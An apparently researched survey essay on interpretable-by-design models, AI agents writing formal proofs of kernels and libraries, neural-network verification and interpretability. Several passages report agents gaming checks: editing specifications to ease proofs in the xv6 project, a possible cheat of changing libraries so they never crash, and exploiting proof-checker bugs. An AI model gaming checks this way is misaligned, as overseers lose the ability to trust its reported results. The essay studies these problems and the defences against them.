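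The quotation mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the answer.

The most convincing result came from a circuit that counts brackets to decide whether a list is nested inside another. It averages a bracket signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 word-pieces give an average of 0.2, but in 100 they give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a new fault is better evidence for an explanation than fitting known examples. However, the researchers had chosen the three circuits they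 studied closely because those circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

### What the sparse models cost

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this, but much of it comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues cite a chip that performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Scattered weights don't fit into blocks, and the researchers conclude that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency "terrible" and says that having to train a new model is also a downside.

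The team also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Making the model wider did improve both its ability and its interpretability when the number of nonzero weights was fixed.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the activity of one into that of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. An edit on a second task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models share some usable structure, but the ordinary model had only four layers, and two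 successful edits do not explain the whole model.

### How much of a sparse model is understood

A small circuit can misrepresent how the full model works. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then tested the circuit search method on a nonsense task in which the "right" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. A sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts. The search can apparently build a circuit from parts that the full model uses differently. The post replaced removed parts with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. The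 result casts more doubt on the search method than on sparse training.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies individual weights without choosing tasks. The researchers removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. Rules held up reliably for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

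Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights have no reliable rule for when they matter, even in tiny models built to be understood. Where such a rule exists, it does not explain what the weight contributes.

### Cheaper restrictions and larger models

Other researchers restrict a model's activity instead of its connections. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model, trained on children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether that neuron would be active on a new example 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model of equal ability and 50% for guessing. The restricted model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one.

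In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) scaled their design to 1.3 billion parameters. It resembles a sparse autoencoder built into the model as a bottleneck before each block of neurons. The neurons can use only the few features that pass through this bottleneck, so the model definitely uses these features.

Mack and colleagues found that training with the bottleneck took about 14 times as long as training an ordinary model at 200 million parameters, and about 8 times as long at 1.3 billion. The smaller model needed 9.4 times as much text and took 1.47 times as long per word-piece. The penalty may shrink with size, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the ordinary models in the comparison had seen at most 3 billion word-pieces, which is very little training. The researchers also left the bottleneck out of attention,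 where it made the features harder to interpret.

The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) says that the model can trace each word-piece it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. If so, the restrictions reduce efficiency far less than weight sparsity does. But tracing an answer to a concept doesn't explain how the model determined that the concept applied, so Steerling-8B offers a weaker explanation than a circuit does.

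### When developers accept restrictions

Software developers accepted restrictions when the restrictions barely slowed the software, as with seL4, or when they would have followed most of the rules anyway, as at Airbus. Restrictions were also easier to accept because they could apply to a small part of a system. A verified kernel can run an unrestricted copy of Linux, and an eBPF program is tiny compared with the kernel it extends.

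Outside pressure mattered too. Airlines can't fly passengers on an aircraft until a regulator has approved the aircraft and its software, and Linux won't load an eBPF program that fails the check. In each case developers also got a definite benefit, such as a proof that the program has no runtime errors.

Frontier models meet few of these conditions. If the computation used to train them grows fourfold a year, a developer whose method needs 8 times as much computation would be a year and a half behind its competitors, and one whose method needs 1,000 times as much would be five years behind. Their models would also cost more to run. No regulator withholds approval from frontier models that nobody can analyse, and such a rule would be hard to write while most of the weights in the best sparse models are still unexplained.

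Restricting only a small part of the system is more promising. A developer could train a small interpretable model to monitor a large ordinary one, as seL4 confines Linux. However, seL4 can isolate programs without analysing what they do, whereas a monitor may have to assess work beyond its ability. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. That would avoid rebuilding the frontier model, but the explanation would be only as reliable as the bridges, which have so far been tested on a four-layer model.

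## AI agents as the labour for proofs

Restricted languages and purpose-built kernels make proofs easier by limiting what programmers can write. In 2026 proofs also began to take much less human work, because AI agents started writing them. These agents are language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results, often for hours without help. They make many mistakes in their proofs, but a proof assistant catches nearly all of these automatically.

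### Propose, check, repair

Suppose an agent has to prove that the summing program from the first section is correct, but the invariant it writes leaves out the condition i ≤ n. The proof assistant rejects the last step. The agent reads the error message, works out what is missing, adds the condition and resubmits the proof, and this time every step passes. In a large project, agents repeat this cycle many times, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

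In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) called proof writing one of the best applications for language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he wrote, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

Some arithmetic shows how much the checker matters. If an agent proves a given lemma correctly one time in ten, 50 independent attempts have a 99.5% chance of including at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. Without a checker, even an agent that gets 99 lemmas in 100 right has less than a one in 10^43 chance of getting all 10,000 lemmas of a large proof right, and a person would have to read the whole proof to find the hundred or so mistakes.

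Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again. The checker tests only whether a proof establishes its statement, so it can't detect when the statement is the wrong one to prove.

### Tests on seL4's theorems

The seL4 project contains about 20,000 theorems and lemmas that people have already proved, which makes it a convenient test for AI. For *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small 7-billion-parameter model, AutoReal-Prover, on about 200,000 explained steps from seL4's proofs, excluding steps from the theorems used for testing. The model receives a theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas, and writes the whole proof in one attempt, without a chance to revise it. Isabelle accepted its proofs for 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%). The best earlier result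 on seL4 theorems was 27.06%, on a different and smaller set.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used the checker at every step instead of only at the end. One of their example theorems is that swapping two permissions in the kernel leaves no dangling pointers (pointers to things that no longer exist). An expert's proof takes three short steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, general-purpose models that are now a year old, both failed to prove it, and one attempt relied on a lemma that doesn't exist.

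In He and colleagues' system, a small model trained on seL4 generates several possible next steps, and Isabelle runs each one. Fixed rules repair steps that fail for simple reasons. Two other tools look for counterexamples so that the system doesn't try to prove something false. The system continues from the most promising position, and if it has no more steps to try, Isabelle's own automatic prover attempts whatever is left. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark on which an earlier project had proved 88 out of 1,077, or about 8%.

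The two success rates come from different sets of theorems, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the search helped. Both also leave out the hardest part of the original work, because the models were given theorems and lemmas that people had already formulated, whereas the seL4 team had spent most of its effort finding and proving invariants. A kernel is also not verified while a fifth of its theorems remain unproved. The more practical result is that the system of He and colleagues reduced experts' proof-writing effort by an average of 79.8% when they worked alongside it.

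### A whole kernel in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), two researchers at MIT, went much further and had agents write the proof of an entire kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes the proof, which is about xv6, a kernel of 6,657 lines of C and assembly that universities use for teaching. xv6 runs on several processor cores at once with interrupts switched on, a kind of concurrency that the seL4 designers had avoided, and its programmers did not write it with proof in mind.

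The theorem covers the compiled kernel, which has 8,725 machine instructions, running on a formal model of a RISC-V computer. In one case, it guarantees that if the user types "echo hello world" at the console, the computer can respond only by printing "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This would be false if the kernel mixed up two programs' memory, lost a file, or let two cores interfere with each other. The guarantee also holds if the power fails at any instant and comes back.

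However, a computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. The researchers ran the system and saw that it responds, but they have not proved that every program keeps making progress or that one program cannot obtain another's secret data.

The agents, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq, and other tools generated a further 331,000. The researchers designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The project took 102 days, including building the framework.

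Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a search program that runs on it. They also found a bug in the RISC-V model. One kernel bug involved two pieces of code that write to the same output port. Each checked that the port had room before sending a character, and the agents proved each one correct by itself. But the two proofs could not be combined, because each assumed that its code had exclusive control of the port. If both pieces of code checked at the same moment, when the port had room for only one more character, both would send one and overfill the port.

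The agents needed close supervision in places. One agent spent about two days revising a flawed design, finding a new problem each time. The researchers then had two other agents review the design and passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours. Early in the project, when specifications and proofs shared a file, agents sometimes changed a specification to make the proof easier. The researchers moved specifications and proofs into separate files and made clear which files the agents could edit.

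The most serious near miss came towards the end, when the researchers asked an agent to file away the finished parts of the project. It replied that the proof of crash safety was not finished. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't cover the state in which a crash had left the disk. Rocq checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated, so it didn't flag the problem. An agent had noted it in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full.

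Agents made the most obvious difference in maintenance. Any change to xv6's source code moves instructions and addresses in the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that depend on them. Each time, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. The seL4 team had needed about a person-year to update their proof for one new kind of permission. That change was probably much harder than most of those to xv6, so the times aren't directly comparable, but few people would agree to redo a machine-code proof after every edit. An agent later translated the whole development from Rocq to Lean with far less supervision than the original had required.

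### Effort per line, compared with seL4

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code verified | 7,500 | 6,657 |
| Human effort in person-days | 4,510 | 204 |
| Person-days per line | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 27 | 190 |

On these figures, human effort per line fell about twentyfold. The seL4 column uses the 20.5 person-year figure that includes work on general tools and libraries, because the xv6 project also had to build its framework. The xv6 column assumes that both researchers worked full-time on all 102 days and that nobody else contributed. The reduction would be about 27-fold if they took weekends off, about 40-fold if they worked half-time on the project, and tenfold if other people did as much work as the two of them. The proof lines for xv6 are those the agents wrote, including proofs about programs that run on the kernel.

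Agents account for only part of the difference. By 2026 researchers had a mature library for reasoning about concurrent programs and an official formal model of the processor, neither of which the seL4 team had in 2009. The comparison also leaves out the price of running the agents, which wrote seven times as much proof per line of code as people did.

The two proofs also establish different things. The xv6 proof covers the boot code, the assembly and the compiler's output, which the 2009 seL4 proof assumed were correct. It also covers execution on several cores. The seL4 proof shows that the C code implements a complete abstract specification of the kernel, and the team later added a proof of secrecy, which xv6 lacks. xv6 was harder to verify per line of code, so the twentyfold figure may understate the labour saved. But that figure comes from one small kernel and two experts, and even at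 that rate a kernel of 10 million lines would take about 1,400 person-years if effort grew only in proportion to length.

### From random tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a verification firm, chose libraries for which programmers had already written fuzz harnesses. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes, and a fuzz harness is the short program that passes each input to the library.

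Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned these tests into theorems:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one RISC-V program, adding checks that turn an invalid use of memory into a crash.
2. A tool combines that program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
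3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library, and the tool generates a new theorem about the changed program.

Nobody has to write a specification, which was also one of Astrée's main advantages. The guarantee is far stronger than any amount of fuzzing could give, because the number of possible inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing is unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

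Step 4 gives the agent a way to cheat, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised changes to the libraries, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and kept a record of every change for people to audit.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs for 239 harnesses, totalling about 180 million lines. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, gives a typical size of 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, which is only about twice as long as the compiled xv6 kernel. The project grew by repeating proofs of this size, much as Google covered two billion lines with many small analyses, so the total is little evidence of how large a single program agents can verify. The property proved is also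 weaker than those proved for seL4 and xv6, although some harnesses test for more than crashes, for example that compressing a file and decompressing it gives back the original.

The proofs apply to programs that run one task at a time on RISC-V processors. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that this matters because, on the x86 processors in most PCs, the usual C library runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the RISC-V version before a program reaches its own code. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, compared with 14 for RISC-V.

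The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Leip's team began work on x86 in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had published a proof that covers a program's entire run. The proof assumes one particular processor model and allows the program to crash during startup, and the x86 work still covers far fewer than 123 libraries.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind chose a stronger property to prove about libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the proofs, which cover the code as compiled for the ARM processors found in most phones. Cryptographers had already analysed Signal's protocol, but a bug in the program that implements it can still leave messages unprotected. The agents proved, among other properties, that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages, and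 that a conversation becomes secure again after such a theft.

One agent drafts the specifications with human guidance. A team of other agents then works on the proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the specification that people approved. This prevents the problem Kaashoek and Zeldovich had with shared files, where the agents writing proofs could change what they had to prove.

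Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. (DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), says only "over three million".) The proofs concern a small program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out, and don't cover the whole library.

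### Mistakes in the checker

All of these projects depend on the proof checker. If a bug lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement, an agent may find it. People who write proofs rarely hit such bugs by accident, but agents make far more attempts, and training may have rewarded them for whatever the checker accepted. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that people can write formal code badly too, and that plans to use it in building superintelligent AI should account for this.

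One defence is to run each proof through several checkers written by different people. According to slides from the Lean proof assistant project (Lean, 2026), disagreements between checkers expose bugs that no single checker would catch. A false proof would have to pass every checker, which is much less likely unless they share a fault.

Translating a proof into another system can also reveal errors in the models it relies on. When an agent moved the xv6 proof to Lean, it found that Lean's version of the RISC-V model evaluated B in conditions such as "A and B" even when A was false. This error matters if evaluating B changes something. The tool that translated the model had introduced the error, and Lean's checker would have accepted valid proofs about a processor that behaves differently from RISC-V.

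A verified program also runs on software that nobody has verified. In kirancodes, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher tested a verified version of the compression program zlib with random inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The error was not in the checker or in anything the proof covered. Csmith had earlier found errors in the unverified parts of CompCert.

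### Proving the wrong thing

Faulty specifications are a bigger problem than faulty checkers. Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. They wrote a small library to illustrate this, which opens a file, reads from it in pieces and closes it. When a caller requests more bytes than remain in the file, the library should reduce the request to the number remaining, but it mistakenly limits the request to the length of the whole file.

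If a caller asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the first read is fine. Only 24 bytes then remain, but the library checks the second request against the full 64, allows it, and reads 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz harness opens the file, reads once and closes it. The mistake is harmless on a first read because the whole file still remains, so the theorem that the harness never crashes is true for every input, even though the library is unsafe. We can't infer from a constructed example how many of the 123 libraries have faults like this, but reading a file in several pieces is normal.

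Agents can introduce errors when they write the specification as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites an agent whose Lean statements were valid code 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

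Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that does formal verification, so they have some interest in saying that specifications need experts. But people without that interest have found similar problems, and not only in AI's work. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes an audit, by three sets of agents, of a benchmark of 161 programming problems with formal specifications. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every one.

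The xv6 project gives more direct evidence that specifications now limit the speed of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that changing specifications took longer than any other part of developing the proof. They would find that a specification was too weak, strengthen it, repair everything that depended on it and then find the next weakness. Each round took about an hour. Agents helped here, because asking one to attempt a doubtful theorem was an easy way to find out where the theorem failed.

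An agent can draft a specification as quickly as a proof, but no checker can determine whether the specification matches what people wanted. Some mistakes are easy to test for, such as an assumption that can never be true. To find the rest, someone has to read the specification, and specifications are no longer short. The console theorem for xv6 depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, not counting a 21,000-line model of the processor. Those definitions are more than two-thirds as long as the kernel's source code, whereas the abstract specification of seL4 was a third of the size of the C code. Other projects can reuse the processor model without checking it again, but people have to check the definitions for each new program.

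Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn each input into a sequence of calls to the library, in any order and number that the library's rules allow. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. In the example above, the attempted proof would fail and expose the bug. They had agents write such harnesses for 29 libraries, checked them by hand and published them as challenges. Proving them will be harder than proving fuzz harnesses, because the agents will need invariants that hold after any number of calls.

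## Proofs about neural networks

A trained neural network is also a program, and in some ways a simple one. Most of the networks that researchers have tried to verify contain no pointers or loops. They multiply, add and apply a few fixed functions, and abstract interpretation can bound the results of all these operations.

Deciding what to prove about a neural network is hard, because nobody can write down exactly which images show a cat. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one input cannot change the output. For a photo that a network labels "cat", the theorem might be that the label stays the same as long as no colour value moves by more than one step on its scale of 0 to 255. A small photo with 3,072 colour values has more than 10^1,400 such variants. The theorem covers all of them, but they look the same to a person, and it covers no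 other photo. It also doesn't show that "cat" was the right label.

### An example with two neurons

This network has one input, x, and two neurons, a and b:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
y = a − b
```

Each neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, as neurons in many real networks do. Suppose the network answers "yes" if y is above 0.25. When x is 1, y is also 1, so the answer is "yes". The table shows what interval bounds can prove when x may differ from 1 by up to a given amount.

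| Allowed change | x | a | b | y = a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 0.5, only x ≤ 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5, only x ≥ 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

For a change of 0.2, y stays above 0.25 and the proof is complete. For a change of 0.5, the intervals allow y to be 0. This is a false alarm, because the intervals combine the lowest a, which occurs when x is 0.5, with the highest b, which occurs when x is 1.5.

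A tool can remove the false alarm by splitting the problem at x = 1, where b switches on. In both halves y is at least 0.5, so the answer is always "yes".

The tool can also bound b by a straight line instead of a number, which is called linear bound propagation. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, b is never more than 0.5x − 0.25. So y is at least x − (0.5x − 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.25, which is never below 0.5. Because the line reflects how b depends on x, the tool doesn't have to split the problem into cases. In larger networks the lines are often too loose, and tools then split the problem as well. Each split can double the work, so a network with n neurons may need up to 2^n cases.

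### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of 45 networks from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer.

In principle, a proof about 300 neurons can require checking about 10^90 cases. Reluplex delayed splitting neurons into cases as long as possible, and after it had split about 10% of them, the bounds often determined the rest. Like a SAT solver, it also traced each contradiction back to the choice that caused it. It proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Among the properties it checked on many networks, the slowest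 took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

Since 2020, researchers have compared tools in a yearly contest, VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics chips, scored highest at VNN-COMP (2021). It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and in July 2026.

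*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers had Claude Code write it in two months, so AI agents are making verifiers, as well as proofs, easier to produce.

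The 94% applies only to questions that people selected for a contest. The networks and properties vary widely:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every colour value |
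| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The label survives small changes |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The output stays above or below a given number |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

As with program analysers, the strongest properties have not been proved at the largest sizes. The collision-avoidance theorems cover whole ranges of situations, while those for VGG16 cover only inputs close to single images. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. The transformers, which are closest in design to language models, have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues,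 2026) describes an urgent need for better methods for verifying transformers.

VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as a collision-avoidance network. If we count its entry into the contest in 2022 as a success, the largest network that verifiers could handle doubled in size about every four and a half months between Reluplex and 2022. But VGG16 was still the largest network in the contest in 2025 and 2026. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG16. Developers now seldom publish the sizes of frontier models, so the current gap is uncertain, but if those models double in size every year, it has grown by a factor of 16 since 2022.

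Training can make networks easier to verify, but it also makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in this way. α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions about them within 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of one classifier was more accurate (85.4% instead of 83.5%), but the share of unsettled questions rose from 6.6% to 14.3%, and the share of images both labelled correctly and proved robust fell from 66% to 60%. The more accurate network was harder to verify, which is a bad sign for frontier models.

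The proofs also provide less assurance than those for seL4, because nobody requires the tools to write out a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. In 2025 the organisers also found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Bound-propagation tools work from a network's weights and don't use any understanding of what the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated whether that understanding helps. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

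The researchers then worked out how the models did this. A model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so 12 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as 10. The model then copies the number it attends to most.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" aims to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy across all 16.8 million possible inputs, a much broader claim than local robustness. It measures the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

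| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof has to check only inputs made up of their largest number, their last number and at most one other value. If this type of model gets all of those right, it must get every other input right too. For example, the input 50, 20, 30, 40 is covered by the checked inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 50, 20, 20, 40 and 50, 30, 30, 40. There are far fewer inputs to check, and the proof can reuse most of the arithmetic. With five numbers instead of four, trying every input would take 80 times as long, but the second proof would take only about 1.6 times as long.

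The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It can therefore treat many small numbers together, but it assumes the worst about them each time, so it guarantees only 70.2%.

Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, those that used more understanding of the model tended to produce shorter proofs. This is partly by design, since the researchers built the short proofs from their explanation. A more informative result is that proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy when the explanation fitted the model more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this, whatever method produced the explanation, and cites further work from 2024 and 2025 that uses them.

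### Errors with no known structure

The approach ran into trouble where the explanation was incomplete. A model's attention depends on the product of four matrices (tables of weights). One pattern in this product is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so a proof can keep that pattern and treat the rest as a small error.

An even shorter proof simplifies each matrix before multiplying. Each matrix then contributes its own error, and the researchers knew of no structure in these errors that would stop them from adding up. The proof therefore had to assume the worst combination, which gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guaranteed accuracy worthless.

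These models have one layer, and the problem could be far worse in deep ones. If each of 50 layers could double an error, the worst-case bound on the final error would be about 10^15 times the original. In practice errors may largely cancel out, but a proof needs a reason why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason a person could understand. They suggest arguing about typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

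In interpretability, an explanation may predict a model's behaviour on nearly every test and still be useless for a proof, because the small part of the model it leaves unexplained can make the bound too loose.

### Can proof make AI safe?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should rely on proof to control AI systems more capable than people, since even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. An untrusted AI could find the proofs, because a simple checker can confirm them. To avoid proving theorems about billions of weights, they proposed having AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that verification tools can check.

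David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows the AI will meet the specification if the mathematical model is right. The verifier might check each plan before the AI carries it out, much as Linux checks an eBPF program before running it, so nobody would have to understand the network.

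Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson object that nobody can specify the properties people most want, such as an AI system doing no harm. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson adds that proofs are about symbols and apply to the world only as far as the symbolic model matches it. Proving a DNA sequence harmless, for example, would require an extremely accurate model of the human body.

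Supporters of proof can answer that a specification can be useful without capturing all human values. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications and models of different strengths, and for guarantees that limit the probability of harm without ruling it out. Critics can reply that a probability calculated from a wrong model is also wrong, and that an AI system may cause harm in ways that a narrow specification doesn't cover.

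Even results on small networks give the critics some support. One property in the Reluplex study required that a network never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. People then judged the behaviour acceptable, so the specification had been wrong, even for a system with five inputs and five possible outputs.

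Language is harder still. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark converts generated rewordings of each sentence into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around them. A tool can prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box, but no theorem shows that every way of asking the question falls inside it.

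The tools for stating properties are young. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes more than a dozen verifiers that support a shared specification language. Before its 2026 version, that language could not express properties that compare two runs of the same network.

AI agents have since strengthened Tegmark and Omohundro's case that machines can do the labour that proofs require, but the critics' objection still stands. Proof looks most useful for properties of the ordinary software around the AI. Engineers can specify that a program must not open a network connection, and the proofs about seL4 and xv6 suggest that they could verify the code that enforces this. They have no comparable specification for whether the messages an AI system is allowed to send will mislead their readers.

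## How far mechanistic interpretability has got

Developers can look inside a model for signs that it is about to deceive someone, even without a specification of honesty. Researchers have been able to look inside very large models since 2023, but they have made much slower progress in explaining what those models do.

### Two circuits traced by hand

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the separate units of its attention mechanism. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass this on to the last heads in the circuit, which ignore "John" and copy the other name.

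When the researchers froze everything else in the model at its average activity, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". But when they disabled the three heads that do most of the copying, the preference fell by only about 5%, because backup heads took over. So researchers can't conclude that a part does nothing just because switching it off changes nothing.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* uses this circuit to ask how explaining an arbitrary part of a model would help find deception, and the researchers had no answer in 2022.

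In July 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried similar techniques on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model, after selecting the right answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the matching letter. They found a small set of attention heads that do this, apparently by detecting something like "second item in the list". That explanation worked for answers labelled A to D, but only partly for answers labelled with random letters. They did not try to explain how Chinchilla determines which answer is right.

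In eight months, researchers had moved from analysing GPT-2 Small to analysing Chinchilla, a model about 560 times larger. The share of the model's behaviour they explained had probably fallen, because Chinchilla can do far more than GPT-2 Small and they explained an even narrower piece of it.

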